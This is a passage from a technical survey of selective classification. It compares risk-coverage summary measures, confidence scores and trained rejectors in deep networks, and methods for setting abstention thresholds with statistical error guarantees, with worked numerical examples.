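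AURC depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well the scores rank its answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) tried to isolate the ranking by subtracting the AURC of an oracle, an imaginary score that places every right answer above every wrong one. The oracle's risk is zero until all the right answers have been accepted, and then rises to the classifier's overall error rate *e*. The area under its curve is approximately *e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*). The difference between the two areas is the excess AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

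AUROC measures ranking alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The capitals table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.83.

The fourth measure comes from Traub and colleagues, who replaced the risk with the joint error rate and plotted that against coverage. They call the area under this curve AUGRC. It equals the joint error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so it brings back the quantity that Chow used in 1970. It also follows directly from AUROC and the accuracy *a*, the share of all answers that are right:

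AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

The first term is the penalty for bad ranking, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. AUGRC ranges from 0 to 0.5. It is half the probability that two randomly drawn answers are either both wrong, or one right and one wrong with the wrong one having the higher confidence score. For the capitals, it is 0.12.

The "Atlantis" trick affects the four measures differently:

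| Measure | Better when | Original answers | With "Atlantis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | lower | 0.189 | 0.222 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.120 | 0.145 |

The system has become worse, and AURC and AUGRC both reflect that. Excess AURC and AUROC improve because they compare the ranking only with the errors the system makes. Geist and Wilkinson described this problem in 1992, and it is a good reason to distrust a paper that reports excess AURC or AUROC without the accuracy.

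### An ideal classifier falls short of the oracle

The earlier example, in which the top posterior probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, shows how hard the oracle is to match. That classifier knows the true posteriors, so its scores are perfectly calibrated and no system could rank the inputs better from the same information. Its risk is a quarter of its coverage, so the area under its risk-coverage curve (AURC) is 0.125. An oracle with the same overall error rate, 25%, has an AURC of about 0.034.

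| Coverage | Risk of the ideal classifier | Risk of the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

The excess AURC of 0.091 comes entirely from inputs whose labels are uncertain. Suppose that for each of 100 inputs, the most likely label has a probability of 0.6. About 40 of the answers will be wrong, but nothing in the inputs shows which ones. The ideal classifier gives all 100 the same score, while the oracle uses the true labels to rank the right answers first.

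The other measures show the same limit. The joint error rate is a quarter of the square of the coverage, so AUGRC is 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.031 for the oracle. The best possible AUROC on these inputs is only 0.72, though a reader who saw that value in a paper might conclude that the confidence scores were mediocre.

### How the summaries can mislead

Traub and colleagues object to AURC mainly because it gives too much weight to confident errors. When answers are ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place counts at every level of coverage and makes the risk 100% at the lowest. An error in tenth place counts only once the system gives ten answers, so it adds at most 10 percentage points to the risk. In a test of 10,000 answers, an error in first place adds 14 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the list, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

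As a result, a system can be less accurate and worse at ranking, yet have a better AURC. Here are two invented systems that each give ten answers, listed from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | W R R R R R R R W W | R R R W R W W W R R |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |
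| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.170 |

System A loses on AURC because its first answer is wrong. Anyone who plans to accept only the top three answers should also prefer B, which gets all three right. But the risk at very low coverage depends on a handful of test items, and in a real test some of those may be mislabeled.

Traub and colleagues found that one method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another but a worse AURC. That method made 446 errors, and just four of them produced the first four peaks in its risk curve, which covered the most confident 27% of the photographs. The photographs behind the confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of 13 confidence scores made the top three on five of six datasets. The rankings of the scores were stable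 when the researchers resampled the test data, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

Excess AURC also still depends on accuracy, even after the oracle's area is subtracted. If the scores are random, the risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so AURC equals that error rate too. The excess is then −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is the accuracy. That is 0.216 for a classifier that is right 75% of the time and 0.049 for one that is right 95% of the time, although neither ranks its answers better than chance.

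AUGRC avoids these faults, but it adds little to AUROC when comparing two confidence scores from the same classifier. Accuracy is then fixed, so AUGRC is a linear function of AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this point about two ways of reading confidence from a single predictor, and confirms it to within 0.00001 on experimental results. If both measures favour the same score, their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the score is better.

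Every area also averages over levels of coverage that a user may never choose. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score had the better area, but the other was 8.2 percentage points ahead at the chosen operating point, though neither difference was statistically clear. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that is best at 50–70% coverage, and so has a good area, but is worse than competing methods at 80%. A hospital that needs 80% coverage should compare the risks at that level and ignore the area.

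Papers don't always say which part of the curve they measured. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a comparison of signals for judging a language model's reasoning. One signal was a flag that marked 221 of 300 answers as trustworthy, and another was a count that put the same 221 first but also ranked the other 79. The published areas for the two were consistent with stopping at 73.7% coverage, where the ranking of the last 79 makes no difference, but the published value for the oracle, a perfect ranking, was not. At 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.08 over the full curve and about 0.01 if the curve stops at 73.7%. The 2026 paper calculated the area both ways. The original claim that the flag beat every low-compute alternative failed both ways, although it held both ways for one combination of model and dataset, and for another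 only with the shorter curve.

AURC, as papers usually calculate it, also treats all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every level of coverage, and so the same AURC, even though one makes more serious errors. If one assistant gets a film's release date wrong and another gets a drug dose wrong at the same place in the ranking, any measure based only on right and wrong gives both errors the same score. *UtilityBench* also proves that the system with the better AURC can be the less useful one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk in a way that allows other measures of loss. A researcher could use one that weights errors by how serious they are, but someone would first have to assign a number to each error.

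Some properties don't appear on the curve. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. Besides risk, they checked whether each method achieved its target coverage, whether it rejected some classes more than others, and how it behaved on unfamiliar inputs. Most methods did not differ significantly, and the best one depended on which criterion the user cared about most.

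### What the gap to the oracle consists of

A large gap between a system and the oracle may come from poor confidence scores, which a developer can improve, or from noise in the labels, which nobody can remove by changing the scores. Rabanser and Papernot tried to separate the causes. At each level of coverage, they take the oracle's accuracy minus the system's accuracy, and the area under that difference is the excess AURC. They then show that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

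| Term | What it measures | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Uncertainty about the true label, averaged over accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one | A larger or better model |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs at that coverage | Scores that reorder the answers |
| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test | More test data |
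| Remainder | Imperfect training, and differences between training and test data | Better training or adaptation to the new data |

The ranking term compares the inputs that the system accepts with an equal number that have the highest true probability of a right answer. It is zero for the ideal classifier in the evenly spread example, and a better model could not improve on that classifier, so only label noise is left. The noise term equals the gap up to 75% coverage and exceeds it above that. At full coverage, the noise term is 25 percentage points, but the gap is zero because the oracle has to accept the errors too.

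The five terms therefore give only an upper bound on the gap, and a developer can't read them as shares of it. The approximation term is also flawed, because its formula doesn't measure the sensible idea behind it. The formula takes the difference between the probability that the classifier is right and the probability that the label is 1. When the best possible classifier correctly predicts 0 with 90% certainty, those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the term is large even though no better classifier exists.

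Rabanser and Papernot tested the terms one at a time. Adding noise to artificial data lowered accuracy at each level of coverage, and more flexible models had smaller gaps. They found the same pattern with two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy was 59.6% for the smaller model and 74.5% for the larger, and excess AURC was 0.107 and 0.082. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 56.2% for the smaller model and 68.9% for the larger, and excess AURC was 0.114 and 0.091.

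Higher accuracy alone would account for these smaller gaps. The ratio of each excess to what random scores would give at the same accuracy is 0.35 for both models on ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, it is 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. The larger model answered more questions correctly, but by this measure it was no better at ranking its answers.

The test of label noise in language models is also hard to interpret. For the smaller Gemma model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter classed as noisiest. Random scores can't produce an excess above 0.37 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was of little use on the second group. But Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. Most exam questions have a definite answer, so disagreement may mean that a question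 is hard rather than that its label is noisy, and a better model could close that part of the gap.

### What recalibration can close

Recalibration can narrow the gap only if it changes how the answers rank by confidence. Temperature scaling can do this when there are three or more classes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. With the standard softmax, the first has the higher confidence, 0.58 against 0.51. Dividing all the outputs by 3 reverses this, to 0.41 against 0.43. The first input has two classes moderately close to its top class, while the second has one very close and one distant, so flattening the outputs lowers the first input's confidence more. With two classes, temperature scaling can never change the ranking, because there is only one other class to compare with the top one.

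Temperature scaling cannot add information that a classifier's outputs lack. To test whether a classifier's internal features contained more useful information, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict from those features whether each answer was wrong. They measured how much better it predicted errors than the classifier's own confidence did, and how this advantage changed during training. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed for any method, which suggests that the confidence scores already used most of the available information. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for ordinary softmax scores, with or without temperature scaling, so those scores were missing useful information. It stayed near zero for ensembles of five networks and for self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels as the network learns. On photographs of 196 types of car, the advantage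 was small only for the ensembles.

A developer can use the same test to decide whether to pursue better scores. If the second network clearly beats the classifier's confidence, the ranking can improve without any change to the classifier's answers. A failure to beat it is less conclusive, because a larger network or different features might find errors that this one missed.

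## Confidence scores and trained rejectors in deep networks

To rank a deep network's answers better, a developer can compute a different confidence score from an ordinary network or train the network to reject, so that it learns a score along with the labels. In 2019 trained rejectors seemed clearly better, but in later experiments the ordinary score worked better than the learned one, even in networks trained to reject.

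### The largest softmax output

The simplest score is the largest softmax output, which requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. They trained ordinary classifiers and measured how well the score distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones on the test data.

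| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 53% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 69% |

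The ranking is useful on every task, but the scores are poor probabilities. With a reject cost of 0.2, Chow's rule would accept any CIFAR-10 answer with a score of 0.8 or more, which would let many errors through. Softmax is partly responsible, because its exponentials turn small differences in the raw outputs into large differences in confidence. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the raw outputs gives 88% confidence, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the score separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

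Even a confidence score that ranks answers far better than chance rejects many correct ones. If a system withholds its least confident answers first on CIFAR-10, an average of 43% of the withheld answers are wrong, compared with 5% if it withholds answers at random. The average is taken over every possible share of errors caught. On average, then, more than half of the withheld answers would have been right, much as Geist and Wilkinson found with hand-printed digits.

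Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why the score works, but they offered some evidence from a digit classifier. When the network labelled an image as an 8, the neurons in its second-to-last layer that respond strongly to an 8 were much more active if the label was right than if it was wrong, and the difference extended over many neurons. A misread 3 presumably matches only some of the patterns that make up an 8, so the raw output for 8 is lower.

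In 2025 Rabanser and Papernot still described the largest softmax output as a popular score.

### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching neurons off after training. It runs the same input through the network many times, with different neurons off each time, and assigns higher confidence when the output for the most probable class varies less.

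In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared this score with softmax on VGG-16, a standard image network. The two risk-coverage curves were nearly identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, softmax had a risk of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout had a risk of more than 20%.

One possible reason is that the variance measures only how much the thinned networks disagree. Suppose a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, and every pass gives the 3 a probability of 0.55. The variance is zero, so the dropout score ranks this digit among the safest inputs, while softmax ranks it near the bottom. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog, so ambiguous inputs should be common there.

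Softmax doesn't always give the lowest risk. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports a comparison on photographs of cats and dogs in which the risk at 80% coverage was 0.55% with dropout and 0.68% with softmax. But the dropout score required 100 passes through the network per photograph, while softmax needs only one.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Developers can score its answers by averaging the networks' largest softmax outputs or by computing the entropy of their outputs, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks, which took about ten times as long to train as a single network.

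### Putting the reject cost into the training loss

None of these scores affects how the network learns. A more direct approach is to train a system to minimise Chow's cost, which is 1 for each error and *d* for each rejection. But networks learn through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes neither the label nor the decision to reject. The cost then stays the same, so it can't be used to work out which direction is better. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, which changes gradually and whose minimum leads to the same decisions as minimising Chow's cost.

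Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) analysed a surrogate loss for two classes. The classifier gives each input a number, positive for one class and negative for the other, and rejects inputs whose number is close to zero. The loss falls by 1 as the number moves one unit from 0 towards the true class. In the wrong direction it rises (1 − *d*)/*d* times as fast, which is 4 times as fast when *d* is 0.2. If an input has a 70% chance of being positive, raising its number from 0 reduces the expected loss by 0.7 per unit for the chance that it is positive, but increases it by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the chance that it is negative. The best number is therefore 0, and the system rejects. At 90% the reduction is 0.9 and the increase is 0.4, so it answers. The two are equal at 80%, which is Chow's threshold.

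Cortes and colleagues (2016) trained two functions together, one to predict and one to reject. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) divides later work into score-based methods, which use the classifier's own scores to decide what to reject, and predictor-rejector methods, which learn a separate function for this. A separate rejector can help when the classifier's score ranks its errors badly, as distance from a linear decision boundary sometimes does.

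### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet applies joint training to deep networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv motivate it with the example of a ten-topic course whose exam lets students choose five of the ten questions. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who spreads the same effort over all ten. By the same argument, a network that will make predictions for only 70% of its inputs shouldn't use capacity on the other 30%.

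The network has a shared body that turns the image into a list of features, followed by three small output sections called heads. The prediction head gives the label. The selection head gives a number *g* between 0 and 1, and the network answers if *g* is above 0.5. The auxiliary head also predicts the label, but only during training.

The developer chooses a target coverage *c*. If ℓ is the prediction loss on each input, the training loss is

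½ [ Σ*g*ℓ / Σ*g* + 32 × max(0, *c* − average *g*)² ] + ½ × (average loss of the auxiliary head).

The first term is the average loss on accepted inputs, with each input weighted by how fully the selection head accepts it. On its own, it would drive the network to accept only a few very easy inputs. The second term prevents this by penalising any shortfall in coverage. Suppose four inputs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 and the target coverage is 75%. The part of the loss in square brackets is then:

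| Inputs accepted | Average loss | Coverage | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.65 | 100% | 0 | 0.65 |
| The easiest three | 0.20 | 75% | 0 | 0.20 |
| The easiest two | 0.15 | 50% | 2 | 2.15 |
| The easiest one | 0.10 | 25% | 8 | 8.10 |

The network needs the auxiliary head because the selection head starts selecting inputs before the body has learned useful features. Without it, the network would overfit early to an arbitrary part of the training set. The auxiliary loss weights every training input equally, so the body keeps learning from all of them.

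The trained networks missed their coverage targets on CIFAR-10. One trained for 70% answered 77% of the test photographs, and one trained for 95% answered 91%. A softmax threshold that Geifman and El-Yaniv set on the training photographs missed by more, accepting only 60% of the test photographs instead of the intended 70%, because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. The remedy is to set the threshold on separate images, which need no labels because coverage doesn't depend on which answers are right. By Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula, 5,000 such images bring coverage to within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

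The selection head also works for networks that predict a quantity, which have no classes and therefore no softmax. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, where the task is to predict strength from ingredients and age, SelectiveNet's mean squared error at 80% coverage was 30.5, compared with 35.5 for dropout.

### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, left the network almost unchanged, adding only a softmax output for abstaining. A classifier with *m* classes therefore has *m* + 1 outputs, which sum to 1. No training example is labeled "abstain", so the network has to learn from the loss when to use the extra output.

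The training loss is modeled on betting on horses. A gambler divides a stake of 1 among the horses and may keep part of it. A bet on the winning horse returns *o* times the money placed on it, and the other bets are lost. The network's outputs for the classes are the bets, and its output for abstaining is the money kept. The gambler therefore finishes with *o* × (output for the true class) + (output for abstaining), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this amount. A gambler who bets everything on the wrong horse finishes with nothing, which makes the loss infinite, so it is worth keeping some money back whenever the result is in doubt.

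The payoff *o* has to be between 1 and *m*. If it is below 1, even a bet on a sure winner loses money, so the gambler should never bet. If it is above *m*, betting equally on every horse makes a profit whichever one wins, so the gambler should never hold anything back.

When only one class is worth a bet and its probability is *p*, the best bet is a fraction (*op* − 1)/(*o* − 1) of the stake. With a payoff *o* of 2.5, the gambler keeps 17% of the stake if *p* is 0.9, 67% if *p* is 0.6, and everything if *p* is 0.4 or less. The ideal abstain output falls steadily as *p* rises above 0.4. It ranks those inputs exactly as the top posterior probability would, so in this simple case it adds no information to the class probabilities.

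Liu and colleagues made a similar point, noting that one can calculate the best rejection score from the predicted probabilities without training the network to produce it. They thought the main benefit of the loss was that the network learned better internal features, with the classes further apart.

Training could fail when the payoff was low. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input. This is plausible early in training, when predictions are no better than chance, because with ten equally likely classes betting returns less on average than abstaining at any payoff below 10. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by training with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data before switching to the loss with the payoff.

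Unlike SelectiveNet's loss, this loss doesn't depend on a target coverage, so a developer can train one network and reach any coverage by moving the threshold on the abstain output. Liu and colleagues gradually turned a handwritten 9 upside down, and the network called it a 9, then a 5, then a 6. The abstain output peaked at each change of label.

Pugnana and colleagues describe a later variant, self-adaptive training, which also changes the training targets. After an initial period, it gradually blends each label with the network's own predictions. If the network keeps giving a label a low probability, the loss shifts weight from that label to the abstain output. Hard or mislabelled examples thus train the network to abstain, whereas the payoff in Deep Gamblers is the same for every example.

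### How large the early gains were

Both papers reported lower risk than softmax on CIFAR-10:

| Coverage | Softmax | Dropout | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.58% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 1.08% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

The relative gains are large, but at low coverage they amount to very few photographs. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's risk is 24% lower than softmax's, or about 22 errors in 7,000 answers instead of 29.

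These figures also don't clearly show whether the networks got better at rejecting or at classifying. Deep Gamblers made fewer errors even when it answered everything, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this complicated the comparison. They took the figures for the other methods from the SelectiveNet paper. A fairer test is SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where Deep Gamblers had a slightly higher error rate than softmax at full coverage (3.24% against 3.21%) but a lower one at 90% coverage (0.76% against 0.89%). This is reasonable evidence of better ranking, but it doesn't show that the abstain output was responsible, since the new loss could also have improved the same network's softmax scores.

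For SelectiveNet, the 6.79% at full coverage doesn't help, because each lower coverage uses a different network. Geifman and El-Yaniv did test whether training for a particular coverage mattered, by adjusting each network to coverages other than its own. The results only weakly support the exam argument. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 80% had a risk of 0.86%, and the one trained for 90% had 0.79%. At 85% coverage, the network trained for 90% again did slightly better than the one trained for 85%. Specialisation helped mainly when the gap between the two networks' training coverages was larger. At 70% coverage, for example, the network trained for 70% had a risk of 0.32%, and the one trained for 90% had 0.51%.

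### Replacing the trained rejector with softmax

Feng and colleagues (2023) separated the two explanations with an experiment in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They took networks trained to reject, ignored the part that had learned to reject, and instead ranked the answers by the largest softmax output for the real classes. The network and its answers stayed the same, so any change in risk at a given coverage had to come from the ranking.

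This replacement lowered the risk by a significant margin at every coverage and on every dataset tested, with no extra computation. It should have made the results worse if the trained rejectors had learned something that the class scores lacked. Feng and colleagues concluded that the earlier gains came from a stronger classifier, and that the trained rejectors were limiting the networks' performance. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) cites the result as showing that explicit selection heads are suboptimal.

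This fits the betting calculation, in which the ideal abstain output gives no information beyond the top probability, and it also fits Liu and colleagues' belief that the better features mattered most. The special losses may still be useful, because a network that can discount hopeless examples during training may overfit less and classify the others better. A developer could train with one of these losses and then discard the rejector. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language models trained to abstain.

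Feng and colleagues also tried to improve the training. They were concerned that the extra class could make a network overfit to easy examples, so they added a loss term based on the entropy of the predictions.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

The papers that introduced these methods used only a few datasets, mostly of images. The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues covers 20 datasets of images and 24 of tables, such as financial records. They tuned each method, trained it for 300 passes through the data, and used separate examples to set its threshold for seven coverage levels from 70% to 99%.

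To compare easy and hard datasets, they divided each method's risk by the risk of always guessing the most common class. The averages for some of the methods were:

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with averaged softmax | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network with softmax | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
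| Regression on the classifier's loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble with averaged softmax had the best average rank at every coverage, but at each coverage at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. Ordinary softmax from a single network came close everywhere, and on two-class problems at 70% coverage its average was slightly better than the ten-network ensemble's. Deep Gamblers was the worst method on two-class problems, with averages of 0.615 at 99% coverage and 0.564 at 70%.

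The comparison partly supports Feng and colleagues. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods at one or more coverages when it used its own selection head, but not when it ranked inputs by softmax. However, a version with both softmax ranking and the entropy term was also significantly worse at one or more coverages. Self-adaptive training never was, even when it used its own abstain output, so a learned output isn't always a handicap.

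The regression method trains a classifier on half of the data and uses the other half to train a second model to predict where the classifier goes wrong. On problems with more than two classes, withholding 30% of the answers gave it the same average as withholding 1%, so its rejections were of little use. Another method, ConfidNet, trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. This target is sensible because that probability should be low whenever the classifier is wrong, while the largest softmax output may be high. Yet ConfidNet was also significantly worse than the leaders at least once. A second network can find errors that softmax misses, as Rabanser and Papernot showed on CIFAR-100, but the benchmark suggests that adding one does not reliably improve the ranking.

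Small differences in the experiment's results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Pugnana and colleagues used one training-test split per dataset and resampled only the test data, so their intervals don't account for random variation in training. They also used only one network design per dataset.

Some differences between the methods don't appear in the average risk. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, most methods rejected that class disproportionately often. With SelectiveNet at 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the answered inputs was 0.375 times its share of the data. With Deep Gamblers, it was 0.413 times. If 10% of loan applicants default, a ratio of 0.375 means that defaulters make up less than 4% of the cases the system decides. The staff who handle the rejected cases see a much higher share of defaulters than usual,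 and may come to treat a rejection as a sign of a bad applicant. The only two methods that avoided the imbalance set a lower and an upper limit on the score for the rarer class and reject the cases in between.

As an ensemble score, entropy ranked ordinary test inputs less well than averaged softmax did, and was significantly worse at least once. But when Pugnana and colleagues showed the image classifiers images of random pixels, which they should always reject, the ensemble answered only 22% of them on average with entropy, compared with 35% with averaged softmax. No method rejected all the random images on every dataset, and on one dataset of tissue images, most methods answered nearly all the random ones.

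### Deferring to a person or a larger model

So far every rejection has had the same cost, but a rejected case usually goes to a person or a larger model that can also make mistakes. This setting is called learning to defer. Soen and colleagues adapt Chow's rule to it by deferring when the model's expected loss exceeds the other decider's by at least the cost of consulting it. If every error costs 1, the reject cost is the other decider's chance of error on that input plus the consultation cost. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of misreading each of two scans, a radiologist has a 5% chance of misreading the first and a 40% chance of misreading the second, and a consultation costs 0.1. Deferring costs 0.15 on the first scan and 0.50 on the second, so only the first should go to the radiologist, but a threshold on the model's confidence would treat both alike. Soen and colleagues tested deferral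 with pairs of image networks in which the larger usually served as the expert. On clean data, a simple confidence threshold did about as well as methods that learned when to defer. The threshold did extremely badly on images of skin conditions when the expert had trained on only a fifth of the examples outside its speciality. Learning to predict which of the two networks would be right worked well on the skin images, but it failed on images of tissue with a similarly specialised expert.

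## Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A developer has to set a threshold for whatever confidence score a system uses. The obvious method is to run the system on labelled examples it did not train on and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than, say, 2% of accepted answers are wrong. In later use, the system will often exceed that error rate.

### Why 2% in validation can become 3%

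Chance is one reason a threshold's true error rate can be higher than its error rate on validation data. Suppose the threshold accepts 500 validation answers and 10 of them are wrong. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of this size would still contain 10 or fewer errors more than one time in ten. Searching for a threshold adds to the problem, because a developer who wants the most coverage at 2% error tends to pick a threshold that happened to have few validation errors above it.

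*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) compares two ways of choosing a threshold. Lin and Dong tested two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on one set of questions about short passages and another from medical exams. They randomly split each set 100 times into calibration data, for choosing the threshold, and test data. When they chose the lowest threshold with at most 15% errors on the calibration data, the risk on the test data exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of the splits. When they instead required an upper confidence bound on the risk to be at most 15%, the test risk exceeded 15% in only 1% to 3% of the splits, but coverage fell from 56–67% to 35–55%.

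### An upper bound from counted errors

The bound comes from asking how high the true risk could be before so few errors became implausible. If a threshold accepts *n* calibration examples and the system gets *e* of them wrong, the bound is the value *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *e*.

The left side is the probability of seeing *e* errors or fewer when the true risk is *b*. The failure probability δ is the largest chance the user will accept of the true risk exceeding the bound. Statisticians call *b* the Clopper–Pearson bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that no tighter bound is possible for a single classifier, and that the usual closed-form approximations are looser.

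With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. For 300 accepted examples and δ = 0.05, *b* is 0.0099, so the developer can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1%. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to 1.6%.

The guarantee holds only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the errors. If they compute bounds for ten thresholds, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried, so that the chances of failure add up to at most δ.

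| Thresholds tried | δ for each | Bound with no errors in 300 | Error-free examples needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.8% | 528 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.5% | 757 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.2% | 986 |

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, uses bisection to limit the number of thresholds it tests. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk, a failure probability δ and *m* labelled examples. The algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and tries the middle score as a threshold. It counts the errors among the accepted examples and computes the bound. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one, each time halfway through the remaining range. The search takes log₂ *m* steps, rounded up, so the algorithm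 divides δ by that number.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the target is 2% and δ is 0.05. The search takes ten steps, and each bound uses δ = 0.005. The first three might go like this:

| Step | Examples accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.8% | accept more |
| 2 | 750 | 9 | 1.2% | 2.6% | accept fewer |
| 3 | 625 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.5% | accept fewer |

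The fourth step would try about 562 examples. An observed risk of 1.2% isn't low enough to certify 2%, even with 750 accepted examples.

Bisection works best when the risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, which it didn't in the capitals example. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that the search may therefore miss a threshold that meets the target. The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried along with its bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this bound can be far from the target when the confidence score is badly skewed, though the user can see when this has happened. The division of δ covers every threshold in the search, so a developer could instead consider all those whose bounds meet the target and keep the one that accepts the most inputs.

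Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with the largest softmax output as the score and a failure probability of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 photographs to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. With a target risk of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test photographs with a risk of 0.92%. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five most probable labels. With a target risk of 2%, a ResNet-50 network answered 59.4% of the test photographs with a risk of 1.89%.

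The test photographs support these thresholds, but the 99.9% certainty does not follow from the formula. On CIFAR-10, the 1% threshold accepted about 3,911 of the calibration photographs, with about 31 errors. If the true risk were 0.99%, the bound Geifman and El-Yaniv report, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time. Dividing the allowed failure probability of 0.001 among the 13 steps of the search gives a bound of about 1.5%, and the same calculation for the ImageNet result gives about 2.3%. Certifying either target at 99.9% would require a stricter threshold, with lower coverage than the published figure.

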